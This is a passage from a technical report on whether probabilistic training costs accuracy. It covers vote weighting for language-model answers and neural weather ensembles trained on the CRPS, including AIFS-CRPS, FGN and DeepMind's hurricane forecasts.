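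Bayesian LoRA methods also need several passes, typically ten. Each pass is short for a multiple-choice question. Samplawski and colleagues ran the draws one after another, which kept memory use about the same as for a single model, but all the sampling methods were much slower. Laplace avoided sampling but needed far more memory, and the gap grew with model size. For a long chain of reasoning, the model has to process the question again and generate a new chain for each draw of the weights, whereas several answers from one fixed model can share the processing of the question.

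Sampling several answers, unlike stating a single confidence, can also improve accuracy, because the user can take a vote. Damani and colleagues found that weighting each vote by its stated confidence worked better than counting votes equally. If three answers are Paris with a confidence of 0.3 each and two are Lyon with 0.8 each, a plain vote picks Paris, but a weighted vote picks Lyon, by 1.6 to 0.9. Keeping the answer fixed and sampling only the written analysis several times takes less compute, and it improved the Brier score slightly.

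Drawing new weights for each group of answers added little to the accuracy of voting among a model's answers. *Improving LoRA with Variational Learning* generated 32 answers to each school mathematics problem with Qwen-2.5-3B and took the most common one. Accuracy was 66.9% with AdamW, 68.3% with weights fixed at IVON's means and 68.7% with weights drawn from IVON's posterior.

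## Weather models trained to produce many forecasts

Weather services have produced ensembles, or sets of many forecasts, for about thirty years, because small errors in measuring the atmosphere grow until they change the forecast. The first neural weather models gave only one forecast each, but newer ones are trained to produce an ensemble. Forecasters now use these newer models, so we can check outside the laboratory whether estimating uncertainty reduces accuracy.

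Most of these models work in steps. The network takes the state of the atmosphere on a global grid, predicts the state six hours later, and uses that prediction as the next input. Sixty such steps make a 15-day forecast, called a rollout.

### Why squared error blurs storms

Suppose that, given everything the network can see, tomorrow's wind speed Y at some place has mean μ and variance v. A single forecast f then has an expected squared error of

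E(f − Y)² = (f − μ)² + v

This is smallest at f = μ, so a network trained on squared error learns the average of the possible futures.

That average may be weather that never happens. For example, a storm might be equally likely to hit town A or town B, bringing winds of 40 metres per second to one and leaving the other calm. Forecasting that the storm will hit A is exactly right half the time and wrong by 40 in both towns the other half, so the expected squared error is 800 per town. Forecasting 20 for both towns always gives a squared error of 400 per town, which is a better score even though the forecast contains no dangerous storm.

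Meteorologists call this the double penalty, because a misplaced storm counts as an error both where it was forecast and where it struck. *AIFS-CRPS* (Lang, Alexe and colleagues, 2024) shows its effect on the neural forecasting system of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). When the system was trained with squared error, its wind maps were much smoother ten days ahead than one day ahead. A version trained to produce an ensemble kept realistic detail throughout.

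### A loss that rewards the right amount of disagreement

The ensemble version trains on the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), a strictly proper scoring rule for a single number. If X and X′ are two independent forecasts from the model and y is what happened, then

CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

A lower CRPS is better. The first term is the average error of a forecast, and the second subtracts half the average difference between forecasts. In town A, a model that forecasts 40 half the time and 0 half the time has an average error of 20 and an average difference of 20, so its expected CRPS is 10. The blurred forecast also has an average error of 20, but it has no spread, so it scores 20. Too much spread also worsens the score, because it increases the first term by more than it increases the amount subtracted.

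Training has to estimate the CRPS from a handful of forecasts. The obvious estimate also compares each forecast with itself, which with two forecasts halves the credit for spread. The "fair" version leaves out those comparisons:

½(|x₁ − y| + |x₂ − y|) − ½|x₁ − x₂|

Lang and colleagues point out that the fair score can fail to penalize a bad forecast. If the truth is 20 and the forecasts are 20 and 90, the fair score is 35 − 35 = 0, and it would still be 0 if the 90 were 900. They therefore mix 95% of the fair score with 5% of the ordinary one, which adds a penalty of 0.875 in this example.

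The forecasts differ because the network receives random numbers. Layer normalisation, a standard component, rescales the values inside a layer, then multiplies and shifts them by learned amounts. In AIFS-CRPS, those amounts depend on random noise, with separate noise for each point of an internal grid. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) describes FGN (functional generative network), a Google DeepMind model that instead uses one list of 32 random numbers for the whole globe. Each new list in effect gives the network slightly different weights. FGN uses this noise to represent aleatoric uncertainty and a deep ensemble of four separately trained networks to represent epistemic uncertainty.

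The CRPS scores each place separately, so it doesn't check whether a model captures how places vary together. Suppose it rains half the time in two neighbouring towns, and always in both at once. A model that tosses a separate coin for each town has a perfect CRPS in both, but it forecasts rain in both towns only a quarter of the time. A referee raised this objection to a later DeepMind paper, according to its published *Peer Review File*. Alet and colleagues think that sharing 32 numbers across 87 million outputs makes it easiest for FGN to learn how places vary together. They tested this by scoring regional averages and maxima, on which FGN was 8.7% and 7.5% better than GenCast, an earlier DeepMind model that learns the joint distribution directly. However, FGN's maps have faint honeycomb patterns in some variables, perhaps because 32 numbers are slightly too few.

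### One forecast against the average of many

A trade-off between accuracy and uncertainty does exist here, and its size is easy to work out. Suppose the model is perfect, so that the truth Y and each forecast X are independent draws from the same distribution with variance v. The variance of a difference between independent draws is the sum of their variances, so one forecast has an expected squared error of v + v = 2v. The mean of M forecasts has variance v/M, which gives

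v + v/M = v(1 + 1/M)

The last column below takes the square root, because weather scores usually report the root-mean-square error (RMSE).

| Forecast | Expected squared error | RMSE, relative to the ideal average |
|---|---|---|
| One sample | 2v | 1.41 |
| Mean of 2 | 1.5v | 1.22 |
| Mean of 10 | 1.1v | 1.05 |
| Mean of 50 | 1.02v | 1.01 |
| Ideal average | v | 1 |

A single sample from a perfect probabilistic model therefore has an RMSE 41% higher than that of a perfect model trained on squared error. Averaging ten samples removes 90% of the extra squared error, but it takes more computation and produces a map as blurred as the deterministic one. No training method can produce a single map that is both realistic and best on squared error.

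Published scores let us estimate this gap for real models. For any ensemble, the average squared error of its members equals the squared error of their mean plus the variance among them. Alet and colleagues report that FGN's spread is close to the RMSE of its mean at all lead times up to 15 days, for the variables they plotted, so its individual forecasts must have an RMSE about 1.4 times that of the mean. For AIFS-CRPS, the ratio is higher for 500 hPa geopotential (roughly, the height at which air pressure falls to half its surface value) outside the tropics, because the ensemble spreads too widely there. Lang and colleagues attribute the excess spread to the starting conditions, which they took from ECMWF's physics-based ensemble and which include extra perturbations designed for that ensemble.

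Direct comparisons with deterministic networks are rarer. *ArchesWeatherGen* compares a probabilistic model with its deterministic counterpart on humidity around Hurricane Teddy in 2020. One day ahead, the mean of 50 samples looked almost identical to the deterministic forecast, while individual samples differed in small details. This matches the theory, but one storm at one day ahead is weak evidence. Further ahead, the ensemble mean could be better than the deterministic forecast, because a deterministic model uses its own blurred forecast as the input for its next step. Forecasting from an average state generally gives a different result from averaging the forecasts made from individual states.

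### Measured accuracy and compute

Most published comparisons are between two ensembles. Lang and colleagues ran 50-member forecasts with AIFS-CRPS from February to September 2024 and compared them with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. For most variables in the lower and middle atmosphere, AIFS-CRPS improved the CRPS and the RMSE of the ensemble mean by 5% to 20%. It was often worse at pressures of 100 hPa or less, probably because the loss gave those levels little weight. On a 30-kilometre grid, its rainfall forecasts were better for about eight days and worse towards day 15.

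FGN's ensemble mean had a lower RMSE than GenCast's for every variable, level and lead time tested, by 5.8% on average and up to 18%. Its CRPS was 6.5% better on average. One of FGN's four networks produced unstable rollouts, so Alet and colleagues discarded it and trained a replacement.

Training on the CRPS needs at least two forecasts per example, which roughly doubles the computation per step. Training the 30-kilometre version of AIFS-CRPS took about a week on 128 H100 chips, or nearly 900 chip-days, with only two forecasts per example to limit the computation. Each of FGN's four networks took 490 TPU-days. Once trained, the models run much more quickly. AIFS-CRPS produces a 15-day forecast in four minutes on one A100 chip, and FGN produces one in under a minute on one TPU. Fifty forecasts need fifty times as much computation as one, but they can run in parallel.

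A developer can avoid most of the extra training. For a model that always gives the same forecast, the CRPS equals the absolute error because its second term is zero. *U-Cast* (2026) therefore trains a deterministic network on absolute error and switches to the CRPS only for the last 15% of the training budget.

*Controllable Probabilistic Forecasting with Stochastic Decomposition Layers* (2025) inserts noise layers into an already trained deterministic weather model, then fine-tunes all the weights. This is another exception to the retrofit claim, although it needs training data and some retraining. The paper says the pretrained network preserves the quality of the deterministic forecast, but fine-tuning changes every weight, so only a measurement could establish that.

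### DeepMind's hurricane model

*Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, *Nature*, August 2026) presents WeatherNext Cyclones, a model based on FGN. It keeps FGN's four networks of about 180 million parameters, the 32 random numbers and the fair CRPS. The main addition is a second source of training data, a database of nearly 5,000 observed storms. The network learns to predict maps of where a storm's centre is likely to be, along with its wind speed and size, and a separate program turns these maps into storm tracks.

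For storms in 2023 and 2024, the mean of the forecast tracks was off by 230 kilometres five days ahead, compared with 335 for GenCast and 370 for ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. The spread of the tracks matched their errors well at most lead times. Three days ahead, the mean of the wind speed forecasts was 3.75 knots more accurate than the forecast from HAFS, a detailed American hurricane model that gives a single forecast.

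These averages avoid the blurring problem because they combine each storm's position and strength instead of the wind maps. If two forecasts place a storm with winds of 40 metres per second at points 300 kilometres apart, averaging the maps gives two weak storms, while averaging the positions and strengths gives one strong storm halfway between.

Averaging the individual forecasts would also lose information. Rapid intensification, a rise in a cyclone's wind speed of at least 30 knots within 24 hours, may appear in only some of them. A forecaster can issue a warning when, for example, 20% of the forecasts show it. On a score that divides correct warnings by the total number of warnings and missed events, WeatherNext Cyclones reached 0.5, compared with just under 0.3 for the leading operational models.

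The hardest comparison is with the official forecasts of the US National Hurricane Center (NHC), whose forecasters see many models before issuing them. In the 2025 Atlantic season, DeepMind's model had the lowest overall track error in a chart published by Michigan Public (2025) that included the official forecast. The NHC's own Atlantic track forecasts that season were more accurate than their 2020–2024 average at every lead time, according to CIRA, a research institute at Colorado State University, although its intensity forecasts did less well.

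DeepMind's lead continued in 2026. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) gives results up to 6 September for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific. DeepMind's track errors were up to 30% lower than the NHC's at five days. The two were about equally accurate on intensity, where a consensus that combines several models and corrects their biases did best. James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief, supplied the figures for both seasons and also co-wrote the *Nature* paper, so a fully independent check would be welcome.

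Two things complicate the comparison with the NHC. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that NHC forecasters have used DeepMind's model since 2025, so the official forecast already benefits from it. The forecasters also give up some accuracy on purpose, because emergency planners need forecasts that don't change sharply every six hours. DeepMind's forecasts for Hurricane Lowell in 2026 had much lower track errors than the official ones, but DeepMind's shifted erratically at first.

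### How much of the credit belongs to the training

The hurricane results show that a model can estimate its uncertainty and still be the most accurate available, but they don't establish that probabilistic training made it accurate. The model beat GenCast and ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, which are also probabilistic, so the results provide little evidence of how a deterministic network would have performed with the same data and compute.

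FGN also differed from GenCast in size, in the number of networks and in its training on rollouts. Alet and colleagues removed these advantages in their 2025 paper:

| Version of FGN | Average CRPS improvement over GenCast |
|---|---|
| GenCast's size and time step, one network, no rollout training | 2.7% |
| The same, with rollout training | 4% |
| Full FGN, about three times larger, four networks | 6.5% |

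More than half of the full improvement therefore came from components that a deterministic model could also use, apart from whatever the four networks contributed to the spread.

HAFS is deterministic, but the comparison is between an average of WeatherNext Cyclones' forecasts and a single HAFS forecast. In a chart from Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026), the three-day wind error of WeatherNext Cyclones is around 11 knots, which would make the HAFS error about 15 knots, or 1.3 times as large. A single forecast drawn from a perfect ensemble would have an error 1.4 times that of the ideal average. Averaging alone could therefore explain a gap of this size, although HAFS is a different model with errors of its own.

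In the *Nature* paper, Alet and colleagues found that training on the storm database also improved track forecasts, by about six hours of lead time at long range, out of an advantage of roughly 24 hours over GenCast. The database probably helped intensity forecasts more, because ordinary weather data on a coarse grid understate a storm's strongest winds, and a CRPS-trained model can only learn the distribution in its training data. Lowry writes that ECMWF's AI model rivalled DeepMind's on tracks in 2025 but forecast intensity worse than simple climatology would have, and warns that its ensembles still forecast storms that are too weak. A correction added after training cut the intensity error of ECMWF's single-forecast version to a third of its previous size in tests on 2025 storms.

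Accuracy and uncertainty estimates do not always improve together in later models. *WeatherNext 3* (2026) reports small but consistent gains over the previous version in the accuracy of its storm track and intensity forecasts. However, its forecasts of intensity and storm size have too little spread, and this problem has worsened since the previous version. The suspected cause, according to the paper, is that the larger network overfitted the storm data.

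Probabilistic training can also reduce accuracy when developers leave out other steps. *Sonny-ENS* (2026) describes a small ensemble model that took 2.7 days to train on one A40 chip. After CRPS training alone, its forecasts drifted in the tropics. By day 15, the ensemble mean's RMSE for 500 hPa geopotential there was 146% higher than after further training on rollouts, which removed the drift. Across the model's forecasts as a whole, skipping the rollout training worsened the CRPS by 2.8%. Using a network less than a third of the size worsened it by 5.2%, and using one network instead of three worsened it by 0.8%.
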